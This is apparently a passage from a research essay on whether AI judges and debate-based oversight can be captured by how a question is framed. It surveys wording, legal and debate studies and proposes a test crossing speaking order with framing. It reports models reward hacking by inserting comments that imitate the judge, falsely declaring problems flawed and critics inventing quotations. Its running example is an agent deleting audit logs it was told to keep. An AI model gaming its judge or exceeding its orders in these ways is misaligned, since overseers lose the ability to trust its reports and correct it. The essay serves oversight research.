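Naming a wrong label in the question clearly lowered accuracy. The premise row is harder to interpret, because a misleading premise should not raise accuracy from about 60% to 74%. Kim and colleagues describe the question in that row as neutral, but in their list of templates it names the correct label even when the premise points to another. If the models saw those templates, they followed the label in the question over the hint in the premise. The last row is consistent with this, since adding a misleading premise to a question that already named a wrong label did not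 lower accuracy further.

The average hides large differences between models. Mistral 7B was right 88% of the time when the question named the right label and 28% when it named a wrong one, so it mostly gave whichever label the question named. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67% and 61%. Within each family, the larger models were harder to mislead.

On the yes-or-no versions, no model answered every version of even one case correctly. This result probably makes the models look worse than they are, because some versions had the form "This is not a consumer question, correct?", and even people can find a plain yes to that unclear. The models also had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, and Kim and colleagues tested no leading closed model on these cases.

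Asking "Is this a consumer question?" suggests one possibility without mentioning the others, but doesn't strictly presuppose that it is true. Versions that end in "right?" come closer to presupposing it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of suggestion at least as much as that of presupposition.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes loaded terms from loaded premises in questions about ten disputed political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. It covers ten models, including three recent closed ones.

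The test of contested terms used two versions of each question that differed only in those terms. One version asked whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to Russia's "unprovoked invasion". The other used "the Kiev regime" and "special military operation". The test of premises used separate questions with opposing assumptions, such as that immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and that immigration depresses wages.

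The models either rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5 or wrote a short answer. Three of the ten models also acted as judges and placed the written answers on the same scale. The table shows how many points the answers shifted towards a side when the wording favoured it.

| Models | Terms, rating | Terms, written answer | Premises, rating | Premises, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
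| Seven open-weight | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| Three closed | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 1.22 |

Premises had the largest effect in written answers, but this is weaker evidence of a change in the models' views than it appears. A user who asks "How does immigration depress wages?" wants an explanation, and a model that gives one in fifty words may have accepted a false or one-sided assumption without changing its view of immigration policy. The ratings don't necessarily show inconsistency either, because the models rated two separate statements, and someone can consistently believe both that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive and that immigration lowers some people's wages. In about a fifth of the combinations of topic and country, the open-weight models agreed on average with both sides' statements, and these combinations accounted for 38% of the gap in those models' premise ratings.

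The effect of terms is more relevant to framing capture, because both versions ask about the same policy. Changing the terms moved the open-weight models from one side of the issue to the other in 24.0% of rating pairs and 9.8% of written pairs. The closed models switched sides in 7.3% and 1.2%, mostly because of GPT-6 Luna, which switched in 20.9% of its rating pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. All three ran with reasoning turned off, so they might do better in normal use.

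Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that even these wordings are not strictly equivalent. "Unprovoked" is a claim about how the war began. The terms also suggest the user's politics, and the models may have been deferring to the user. When the researchers kept the question neutral and added a short biography of the user, changing the description from conservative to liberal moved the answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points.

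An overseer's form could have the same faults. "Why did the agent clear old log files?" sounds routine, and "Why did the agent destroy audit records?" sounds like an accusation. A judge with the file dates can check "old" and find that many files were less than two weeks old, but it has no similar way to check whether "clear" or "destroy" is the fairer verb.

### When a party writes the question

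Lawyers have long known that choosing the question can help their side. A party that asks the US Supreme Court to hear a case must open its petition with the questions it wants answered. The Court's rules require these to be short and not argumentative, and the Court normally considers only those questions and others they fairly include. The opposing party can propose its own wording when it responds, and the Court sometimes rewrites the question before agreeing to hear the case. With an AI judge, there is rarely a chance for an opposing party to propose different wording or for the judge to rewrite the question in its prompt.

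In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 abortion case, Mississippi asked whether "all pre-viability prohibitions on elective abortions are unconstitutional". The word "all" helped the state, because a single constitutional prohibition would make the answer no. The clinic could have framed the same case as whether the Court should withdraw a right that people had relied on for almost fifty years. But the Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* altogether, which Mississippi's question didn't require, so a party's wording doesn't always confine the judges who accept it.

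In *The Supreme Court and Opinion Content*, Pamela Corley (2008) used plagiarism-detection software to compare the parties' briefs with the Court's majority opinions, and found that the opinions borrow language from the briefs. This is some evidence of influence, but it can't establish capture, because briefs and opinions quote the same statutes and precedents, and a justice who has already decided the case may copy from the winning side. Establishing capture would require evidence that the Court would have ruled differently after reading another version of the question, and court records contain no such comparison.

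A judge who consults a chatbot also writes the question. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman discuss an insurance case in which Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" The question left out that the job also involved digging a pit, building a retaining wall and adding a decorative wooden cap. Mentioning the pit and the wall would probably make a reader think of garden work instead of play equipment.

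Nielsen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 the judge's question ten times each. GPT-4 said yes or leaned towards yes every time, and Gemini 1.5 leaned towards no every time. The researchers didn't vary the wording, so it is unknown whether a fuller description of the work would have changed either model's answer.

Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, came closer to testing issue framing. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the question from *Dobbs* and a question from the 2023 case on race in university admissions. The second asked whether the Court should overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, which had allowed universities to consider race in admissions, and forbid them from doing so. The party challenging the existing law had written each question. Coan and Surden kept the wording the same throughout and varied the instructions about how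 to interpret the Constitution.

Some prompts gave no method. Others told the model to follow a liberal approach that lets constitutional meaning develop over time, or to follow originalism, which looks to what the text meant to the public when it became law. There were two versions of the originalist prompt. The short one only named the method. The long one added that the original meaning is often unclear, and that judges may then consider precedent, the structure of the Constitution and moral reasoning. Both models gave the same answers:

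| Instruction | Are all bans before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule *Grutter* and forbid the use of race? |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Yes | No |
| Liberal approach | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short version | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long version | Yes | Yes |

The last cell is doubtful because Coan and Surden report in their table that the models overruled *Grutter* after the long prompt, but write in their discussion that the models followed precedent in both cases.

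Both originalist prompts named the same method, but the one with a longer account of what that method allows reversed the answer on abortion. In effect, the longer prompt changed which considerations counted. Something similar could happen if an operator told a judge to apply the company's "data-care standard" and described that standard either as protecting records or as keeping systems running.

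Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments and asked them to rewrite their decisions. Both models reversed their decisions in all eight cases. Coan and Surden see this as sycophancy, which seems likely, but the prompt included arguments for only one side, and a model could easily have taken the request to rewrite its decision as a request to change its answer. Coan and Surden call the exercise a simple illustration, and both models are now long out of date.

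### Does a different question deserve a different answer?

A defender of the models could say that most of these changes are what a good judge should produce. A model should answer the question it is given, and it should reason as an originalist when told to.

This defence fails for the yes-or-no pairs that Hwang and colleagues used, because a yes to "Is this response toxic?" and a no to "Is this response non-toxic?" lead to the same decision. The remaining defence, which Sher and McKenzie raised, is that a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings can carry information. Perhaps people ask whether a text is toxic when they suspect that it is, and whether it is non-toxic when they expect it to be harmless. That would give a judge some reason to answer yes to both questions, as the Llama models tended to do, but no reason to answer no to both, which is the more common contradiction for GPT-5.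 And in the war game case, GPT-5 was given the entire response and still described it as both specific and generic.

The evidence from equivalent rewording holds up against the objection, and the evidence on presupposition holds up in part. The multiple-choice results from Kim and colleagues hold up because each case has one correct label, whichever label the question mentions. The loaded terms in *Framing the Narrative* are a borderline case, since the policy stays the same but some of the words add a claim. The results from loaded premises don't hold up, because the models were explaining or rating different things.

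The evidence on issue framing doesn't hold up either. Coan and Surden kept the legal question fixed but told the models which method to use, and a model that uses the method the user chose is just following instructions. Their result shows that the person who writes the instructions can determine the outcome, but not that an advocate could do the same.

Testing that would be harder than testing equivalent wordings, because the answers don't logically determine the decision. A judge who agrees that the need for space justified deleting the logs could still flag the run if something else counts against the agent. None of these experiments on AI models changed the question that introduced the evidence while keeping the final question the same, so it is still a guess whether a judge would pass the run under the space question and flag it under the records question.

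Even where the objection succeeds, it shows only that the judge is not at fault. Suppose the review form always asks the space question, and the judge always answers it correctly. An overseer who passes every run that gets a yes will still pass agents that deleted records they had orders to keep, because of the question the form's author chose.

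## Whether an opponent or critic corrects a slanted framing

In a debate, the side hurt by a slanted question can object to it. If the question on a review form is whether the need for space justified deleting the logs, the debater arguing against the agent can tell the judge that this is the wrong question. The wording then doesn't have to be perfect, as long as someone objects and the judge takes the objection seriously.

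### From lies to framings

The case for optimism starts from Irving and colleagues' claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, though they say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. If it is true, they hope that debate training will settle at an equilibrium (where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone) in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details the other missed.

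As Michael and colleagues describe the original proposal, a judge could also take one debater's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of the other's position. A judge who reasoned this way would see an unchallenged framing as sound.

The idea is still influential. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its company's work. One of their four main claims is that a system which does well at debate is mostly honest. But an honest system can still describe a case in the way that suits it. For the optimistic argument to cover framings as well as lies, five things have to be true:

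1. The opponent can state the slant as a claim that someone could dispute.
2. The opponent notices the slant.
3. Attacking the slant gives the opponent a better chance of winning than arguing within it.
4. The rules give the opponent a turn to attack it and an answer that can win as a result.
5. The judge reconsiders the case after hearing the attack.

An opponent corrects a slanted framing only if all five premises hold. If each held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones did, all five would hold in $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of cases. The 80% is invented for illustration, but an opponent could be good at every step and still leave most slanted framings in place.

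### Stating the slant as a claim

A question is neither true nor false, so the opponent first has to state the slant as a claim it can dispute. This is easiest when the slant is a presupposition. If the form asks, "Was it the need for space that justified the deletion?", it presupposes that something justified the deletion, and the opponent can reply that nothing did. With issue framing, the opponent has to argue that the overseer should decide the case on records and not on space. It can quote a company policy if there is one. Without a policy, the opponent may still be right, but it has less support to cite.

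A slanted wording is hardest to attack when it describes the same facts as the alternative. If a defender truthfully says that the agent kept 60% of the logs, the opponent can only add that the agent deleted the other 40%.

An opponent can challenge a slanted framing without showing that anything in it is false. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose the agent that "said the most useful true thing". "The form leaves out an instruction the agent was given" is true and seems very useful, so an opponent can probably state most slants as claims like this one. But usefulness depends on what the judge is trying to decide, and a judge who has already adopted the space question may see the ninety-day instruction as a side issue.

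The mathematics of debate has the same limitation. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a simple procedure $H$ that reads the debate and accepts or rejects the first debater's case. In a two-turn debate, the first debater can secure a win if

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y),$$

meaning that some opening statement $x$ convinces the judge whatever reply $y$ the opponent gives. Longer debates add more alternating statements. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle far harder questions this way than it could alone.

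The question $q$ appears in every version of the formula, and neither debater chooses it, so the theorem guarantees a correct answer to whatever $q$ is. Perfect debaters could show in one debate that the answer to the space question is yes, and in another that the answer to the records question is yes, without settling whether the run should pass.

### Opponents who follow the other side

An opponent can adopt a slanted framing, just as a judge can. The best evidence from court concerns numbers. In most Western countries the defence recommends a sentence after the prosecution has demanded one, an order meant to balance the two sides' influence on the judge. *The Last Word in Court* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2005) found that defence lawyers moved their own recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand. The judge's sentence then partly followed the defence's recommendation, so some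 of the prosecutor's influence reached the judge through the defence.

A simple model shows how an opponent can make things worse. Let $p$ be the prosecutor's demand in months, $d$ the defence's recommendation and $s$ the sentence, with

$$d = a + bp, \qquad s = c + kp + md.$$

Each extra month in the demand then adds $k + mb$ months to the sentence. With the invented values $k = 0.2$, $m = 0.3$ and $b = 0.4$, the sentence rises by 0.32 months for each month demanded, compared with 0.2 if the defence lawyer ignored the demand. The extra term $mb$ is positive whenever the defence follows the prosecutor and the judge listens to the defence.

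In a later review, Englich writes that the defence lawyers seem unaware of this influence, that expertise doesn't reduce it, and that defendants might do better if their lawyers spoke before the prosecutor. *Combined Anchoring* (2021) weakens part of the case for changing the order. It points out that claims of an unfair disadvantage for the defence relied on an assumption nobody had tested, that the first of two demands has more influence than the second. The finding that the prosecutor influences defence lawyers doesn't depend on that assumption.

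A defence lawyer might also notice the high demand and deliberately recommend a higher number than they otherwise would, because a very low one could sound unrealistic by comparison and damage their credibility. In either case, the experiments tested the effect of a number rather than a framing, since nobody asked the lawyers whether the court was deciding the right question.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, found something similar among AI debaters. In each debate, two copies of a weak model and one stronger model spoke in a fixed order for four rounds. The group's answer was the majority of their final answers, with no separate judge. The researchers tested ten pairings of weak and strong models on 798 multiple-choice questions, with the strong model speaking either first or last.

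To measure influence, they first had each model answer alone. They then looked only at questions where the weak and strong models' solo answers differed and the group ended up with one of those two answers, which was about 45% of all questions. The strong model's influence is its share of these:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{questions where the group chose the strong model's solo answer}}{\text{questions where the group chose either side's solo answer, and the two differed}}.$$

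The researchers also told some models to be more or less agreeable, meaning readier or less ready to go along with others.

| Arrangement | Strong model's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model first | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Strong model last | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong model last and less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong model last and more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Strong model last and less agreeable, weak models more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |

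The strong model had 21 points less influence when it spoke last, although it could read everything the weak models had said and got 62% of the questions right on its own, compared with their 41%. The weak models had two of the three votes, so the strong model could lose even if it kept its answer. But making it less agreeable recovered nearly half of the lost influence, which suggests that it had often given in to the weak models. This isn't certain, because a less agreeable model may also argue more persuasively.

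Making the weak models more agreeable as well increased the strong model's influence by a few points but lowered accuracy by about a point. The weak models were sometimes right, and the group did better than the strong model alone even when the strong model spoke last.

A debater with an assigned side can't give way so easily, because it has to keep defending its answer. But the defence lawyers also had an assigned side, and they still moved towards the prosecutor. Rewarding a debater for disputing the other side's answer may not help it notice an assumption that both sides share. Xu and colleagues tested only whether groups chose correct answers, and all the models read the same question, so their result gives reason to doubt that opponents notice slants but doesn't measure how often they do.

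### Critics who start from the answer

A critic usually starts from the answer's own account of the problem, and may check every claim in the answer without questioning that account.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how critics err. An AI proposer attempted either a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. Depending on the models, between 7% and 20% of all solutions were wrong but endorsed by the critic.

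The researchers had another model, Claude Opus, read transcripts and label the reasoning. In 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases where a critic endorsed a wrong solution, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing and checked the solution within that framing. In 95% to 100% of the reviewed cases where a critic reached the right verdict, it had worked through the problem itself.

These figures are hard to interpret. No human checked the labels, and a critic that misses an error has almost by definition accepted something it should have questioned. The figures don't measure how often critics accept a framing and still reach the right verdict. "Framing" here means the proposer's rule, its way of breaking up the problem, or its expected result. The task was the same for everyone, and the main outcome was correctness.

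One pilot example bears more directly on how a question is framed. In a maths problem about giving candies to 25 students, the proposer took the phrase "regardless of how many questions" to mean that the students could be grouped in any way, and answered 300. The critic checked the derivation and arithmetic and endorsed the answer, which differed from the official one. Elasky and colleagues blame the critic for verifying the number without testing the interpretation behind it. They chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

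The same paper also has some evidence on the other side, that debaters can help expose a bad question without noticing it themselves if somebody reads the debate looking for problems. The researchers collected debates about 1,140 tasks from a popular coding benchmark and had an AI evaluator read each debate alongside the task, its tests and a reference solution. The evaluator flagged problems in 646 tasks, most commonly ambiguous instructions. The researchers treated disagreement between two careful debaters as strong evidence that the task was at fault. But because the evaluator also had the tests and reference solution, we can't tell how many flaws it would have found without the debates.

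### Whether objecting pays

Let $w$ be a debater's chance of winning if it argues within the question. If it attacks the question instead, let $r$ be the chance that the judge accepts the attack, $v$ its chance of winning after the judge accepts it, and $u$ its chance of winning after the judge rejects it. Attacking pays only if

$$rv + (1-r)u > w.$$

The debater arguing against the agent under the space question has a weak position because the disk is full, so let $w$ be 0.3. Suppose the judge accepts the debater's attack on the question 40% of the time, and the debater wins 80% of the time when the attack is accepted and 20% when it isn't. Attacking then gives the debater a 44% chance of winning, which is higher than $w$, so it should object. The optimistic argument works here because the slant hurts one side, and that side would do better under the other question.

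Now suppose the question on the form is, "Was it the need for space or the deadline that justified the deletion?" One debater must argue for space and the other for the deadline, and each starts with an even chance of winning. Both answers depend on the slanted assumption that something justified the deletion. A debater who persuades the judge that nothing did has also argued against its own answer. If the judge still has to pick one of the two, that debater has at most an even chance, so $v$ is at most 0.5. With $r$ and $u$ both at 0.4, attacking the assumption gives at most a 44% chance of winning, so it now lowers the debater's chances. If the judge throws the question out instead, neither debater wins. Either debater would do worse by telling the judge about the faulty assumption, so both would keep quiet.

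This problem comes from assigning answers more than from debate itself. In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers after seeing the question. One could open by saying that nothing justified the deletion, and would then have a strong incentive to defend that view.

Telling debaters to raise such objections may not work if training rewards the opposite behaviour. In a study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions. As a critic, it received a higher reward when the judge voted against the solution. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, while others were told to make the strongest case against the solution. After training, both groups behaved the same way. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

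One of the trained critics' two main strategies was to pick at ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These objections occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. The judge found the other strategy, pointing out skipped steps and unjustified claims, convincing. Most of the problems were presumably well posed, so the judge was probably right to reject the objections to wording. The result shows that training can produce critics who challenge a question's wording, but it doesn't show how well a fair challenge would do.

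Making the judge accept such challenges more readily could backfire. When the researchers trained the model without a critic, one way the model learned to earn high rewards for wrong answers was to declare the problem flawed. If the judge is easily persuaded that a question is faulty, debaters will learn to say so whether or not it's true.

### A turn to object and an answer that can win

The original rules of debate make a late objection risky. Irving and colleagues want each debate to follow a single line of argument, because one line between strong debaters can represent the enormous number of arguments they might have had. A debater who switches arguments loses. In their example, two debaters recommend Alaska and Bali for a holiday, and the one who began with Alaska can't later switch to Hawaii. Under the same rule, a debater might lose by first answering the space question with the cache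 folder and only later saying that the overseer should be asking about records.

This objection doesn't defeat the rule, because the rule assumes fully trained debaters who open with their best argument. Such a debater would challenge the question at the start if that were its best argument. A judge could also decide not to count a challenge to the question as a change of answer.

Short turns also constrain critics. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50–150 words because, in early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. They acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. The critic also has to fit any objection to the framing into the same limit as objections to the answer. Objecting to the framing probably takes more words, because the critic has to explain both what is wrong with the question and why that matters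 to the verdict.

The rules of some critique protocols give the critic no reason to correct the proposer's framing. Under the programming prompts used by Elasky and colleagues, any reasonable interpretation of the problem should count as correct, and nobody should penalise the proposer for how it handled cases the problem left open. A critic who disagreed with a solution that the judge accepted would lose. These rules are sensible for grading code, but they let whoever answers first decide what an ambiguous question means. If the company had told its agent to keep logs for ninety days "where practical", the agent could read that as permission to delete them in an emergency, and the critic would gain nothing by proposing a stricter reading.

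Ignoring ambiguity in the tasks can also distort the results. In an earlier experiment on the coding benchmark with the many flawed tasks, the same group found that judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the problem and the answer. The researchers traced the increase to flaws in the tasks and tests. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January that would naturally be ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed. This was probably the better answer to the question as written, but the test marked it wrong.

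Judges in these studies had to accept or reject an answer or choose from a fixed set of answers, so they could not rule for a critic on the grounds that the question was faulty. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary debate runs and saw no improvement over training without a critic. However, a draw means only that neither side won, so judges still had no way to mark the question as faulty.

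### Whether the judge reconsiders

The best evidence that an opponent can correct a judge comes from the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. It compared an answer alone, an answer followed by a critique, and an answer followed by a critique and a rebuttal. The researchers trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy.

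With the answer alone, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task. By the time training was 30% complete, the model had learned to insert comments imitating the judge into about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate throughout. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near that peak instead of declining. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. Adding a rebuttal did not help further with the normal judge. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting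 it to fewer than fifty words, the version with a rebuttal did best and the version with only the answer did worst.

This result supports debate, because the opponent kept the solver from exploiting the judge's systematic errors. But the judge always had to decide whether the final answer was right, and the experiment never gave it a slanted version of the problem.

Critics also easily misled the weakened judge by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. A judge can therefore be too willing, as well as too reluctant, to reconsider what the question means.

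In another part of the study, the researchers used the answer key to train critics on a fixed set of solutions. The critics learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones accurately, but they improved slowly when their reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its feedback was too noisy to learn from. An opponent who spots a slanted framing could also have trouble convincing the judge of it.

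Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution, and found large differences between judges. The table shows how much the critic improved each judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when its verdict was right.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic (points) | Own checking without a critic | Own checking with a critic |
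|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The two judges that gained nothing did less of their own checking once a critic appeared. In one case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the correct output was 1. The critic, which the rules rewarded for raising such flaws, pointed to that input. The judge replied that the code handled zero as a special case, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

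The judges that did benefit ended up within three points of the critic's own score. They used what the critic told them, so if a critic accepts the proposer's framing, these judges will probably accept it too. Later turns did little to help, as these three judges gave the same verdict after a full debate as after the opening statements alone in 94% to 99% of cases.

A critic can lead a judge to check more of a solution without winning the argument. In one of the puzzles, the proposer described the answer as four copies of the input grid, two of them flipped. A judge who heard only the proposer accepted this description and checked only the parts that the proposer had already matched, although 165 cells were wrong. In the debate, the critic objected that the input shouldn't appear twice, then dropped the point. The judge went back to that objection, tested it against the examples and rejected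 the solution.

### How the objection reaches the judge

A judge may change its verdict after an objection without reconsidering the case. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight language models multiple-choice questions, then challenged each model's answer with a conflicting one from another model. The challenge came either as the user's next message or in a single prompt that showed both answers side by side and asked the model to choose the more accurate one. The first row of the table shows the side-by-side comparison, and the other two show the follow-up messages.

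| How the challenge arrived | Adopted it when the first answer was right | Adopted it when the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31% | 56% |
| As a message with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| As a message saying only what the answer should be | 76% | 93% |

Overall, models adopted the fully reasoned challenge 56.1% of the time when it came from a user and 43.6% of the time when they saw it side by side with their own answer. Seven of the eight models were more easily persuaded by the user's message. Side-by-side comparison separated good challenges from bad ones better, with a gap of about 25 points between the last two columns, compared with 21 for the reasoned message and 17 for the bare assertion.

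The first answer doesn't always have the advantage. Models can accept a confident objection too easily, especially when it seems to come from the user. The experiment changed both the apparent speaker and the layout, so its results don't show which mattered more, and the models are from 2024 and 2025. All the challenges it tested were about which answer was correct, and they accepted the question as written.

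Human overseers may also be reluctant to reconsider because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, list it among the weaknesses of human evaluators, who may prefer an answer because it matches their own false belief. An overseer who already believes that the case is about disk space might discount an objection to that view in the same way. This is only an extrapolation, since confirmation bias normally concerns beliefs about facts, not the choice of a question.

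Feng and colleagues' own experiments tested consistency, not framing or confirmation bias. They measured how often an AI judge's preference between two answers changed when the order of the answers was swapped. Having several copies of a model debate before judging often made the judgments less consistent. For one small model, the inconsistency rate rose from 13% to 33% on easy comparisons and from 39% to 65% on hard ones. A larger model became less consistent on the easy comparisons but more consistent on the hard ones.

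They also found that judges were about 16% less inconsistent when they wrote criteria for each question once and applied them to every pair of answers. This suggests that judges otherwise take some of their criteria from the answers they are comparing. That is closer to framing capture than to a simple error about which answer is correct, although no one in the experiment argued for a different set of criteria.

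### Errors that an opponent can't reach

Whether an opponent helps depends on the kind of error the judge makes. Write the judge's score for a case $x$, after an opponent's reply $y$, as

$$S(q,x,y) = T(x) + B(q,x,y) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $T$ is the score the case deserves, $B$ is the judge's systematic error under question $q$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that averages to zero. Averaging several votes reduces the noise but leaves $B$ unchanged, just as it doesn't remove an order effect that a whole panel shares. Training a model on the average then rewards it for finding cases with a high $B$ as well as cases with a high $T$. This is a simple way to describe what went wrong when Kenton and colleagues trained on answers alone.

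An opponent can lower $B$ if some reply makes the judge see the error. That seems to have happened with the maths solutions, where the critic could point to a missing step. But if the error comes from the question, and the judge treats every objection to the question as irrelevant, then part of $B$ depends on $q$ and $x$ but not on $y$, and no reply can reduce that part.

The same judge could make both kinds of error. Adding a critic might make the judge more accurate on every question with an answer key, yet the judge might still pass the log-file run when asked the space question and flag it when asked the records question.

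## Testing whether a verdict depends on the framing

An overseer can ask a judge about the log-file run twice, once with the space question and once with the records question, to see whether the judge passes the run under the first and flags it under the second. Most checks on AI judges instead swap the order of the two sides and keep the question the same.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether the order of the arguments changed the verdicts of 20 AI judge set-ups on 15 appeals that had divided the real judges. Each prompt gave the facts, a short statement of the central legal issue, and one argument for each party. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the AI judge. An AI model had written the statement of the issue, which was the same in both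 orders, so the test couldn't reveal any slant in it.

### Crossing speaking order with the question

A test that can detect this has four cells, which combine whether side X speaks first or second with whether the judge reads X's or Y's statement of the question. In the log-file case, X could be the agent's defender, who wants the judge to read the space question and wins if the judge passes the run. The evidence, its order and the choice between pass and flag stay the same in every cell.

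Write $p_{1X}$ for X's win rate when it speaks first under its own question and $p_{1Y}$ for its win rate when it speaks first under Y's question. Let $p_{2X}$ and $p_{2Y}$ be the matching rates when X speaks second. Then

$$\text{order effect} = \tfrac12\big[(p_{1X}-p_{2X})+(p_{1Y}-p_{2Y})\big],$$

$$\text{framing effect} = \tfrac12\big[(p_{1X}-p_{1Y})+(p_{2X}-p_{2Y})\big],$$

$$\text{interaction} = (p_{1X}-p_{1Y})-(p_{2X}-p_{2Y}).$$

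The order effect is how much X gains by speaking first, averaged over the two questions. The framing effect is how much X gains when the judge reads X's question, averaged over the two orders. The interaction is how much more X's question helps X when X speaks first than when Y does.

Here is an invented example with 100 independent debates in each cell. The table shows how many X wins.

| | X's question | Y's question | Difference |
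|---|---|---|---|
| **X speaks first** | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| **X speaks second** | 56 | 44 | 12 |
| **Difference** | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The order effect is 14 points, the framing effect is 12 points and the interaction is zero.

An evaluator who used only X's question and averaged over both speaking orders would report that X wins 63% of the time. One who did the same with only Y's question would report 51%. Both evaluations look balanced, and the averaging removes the 14-point effect of speaking order. But the 12-point effect of the question remains, and neither evaluator could detect it without also running the other's version.

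The order and framing effects each have a standard error of

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30+0.58\times0.42+0.56\times0.44+0.44\times0.56}{100}}\approx 0.049,$$

or about 4.9 points, so the 95% interval for the framing effect runs from about 2 to 22 points. The interaction has no factor of one half, so its standard error is twice as large, about 9.7 points. Its interval runs from −19 to 19, which means that this example can't rule out a substantial interaction. Bringing that standard error down to 4.9 points would take 400 debates per cell.

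An interaction between order and framing would change what the overseer should do. Suppose X won 76 debates when it spoke first under its own question, 52 when it spoke first under Y's, and 50 when it spoke second under either question. The average order effect would still be 14 points and the average framing effect 12, but the question would matter only when X spoke first. The overseer could then remove the framing effect by letting Y speak first, whereas in the first example that would leave the effect unchanged.

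### Setting up the debates

In simultaneous debates, the overseer can swap the two turns in each round, as Carro and colleagues did to get 200 debates from 100 pairs of statements. In a sequential debate, the second turn replies to the first, so the overseer can't swap them and has to generate new debates for each order, as Xu and colleagues did. The order effect then includes any benefit from the second debater's extra chance to reply.

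The overseer also has to decide whether the debaters see the question. If they do, their speeches will change with it, and the framing effect will include both the change in the speeches and the change in how the judge reads them. This combined effect is the one that matters in practice. To isolate the judge's part, the overseer can keep the speeches fixed and change only the question shown to the judge. One set of simultaneous debates could then serve all four cells, but the cells would no longer be independent, so the standard error would have to be calculated from differences within each debate.

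Every case should appear in all four cells, unlike the detective stories used by Liu and colleagues, which each had one fixed speaking order. The test also needs more than one case. If all 400 debates in the example concerned the deleted log files, the standard error of 4.9 points would describe only how the judge handles that one run. To draw a conclusion about the judge in general, the overseer should calculate the effects for each case and see how much they vary. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) follow a similar rule in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* and never count repeated or reversed prompts about the same task as independent samples.

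The results should record which side won, not whether the winner came first or second. When Usami and colleagues showed 60 pairs of equally good answers to Llama-3.1-8B in both orders, it always preferred one of the two. It picked the same position both times in 58 pairs and the same answer both times in only two. Measuring only how often it expressed a preference would have made the model look decisive.

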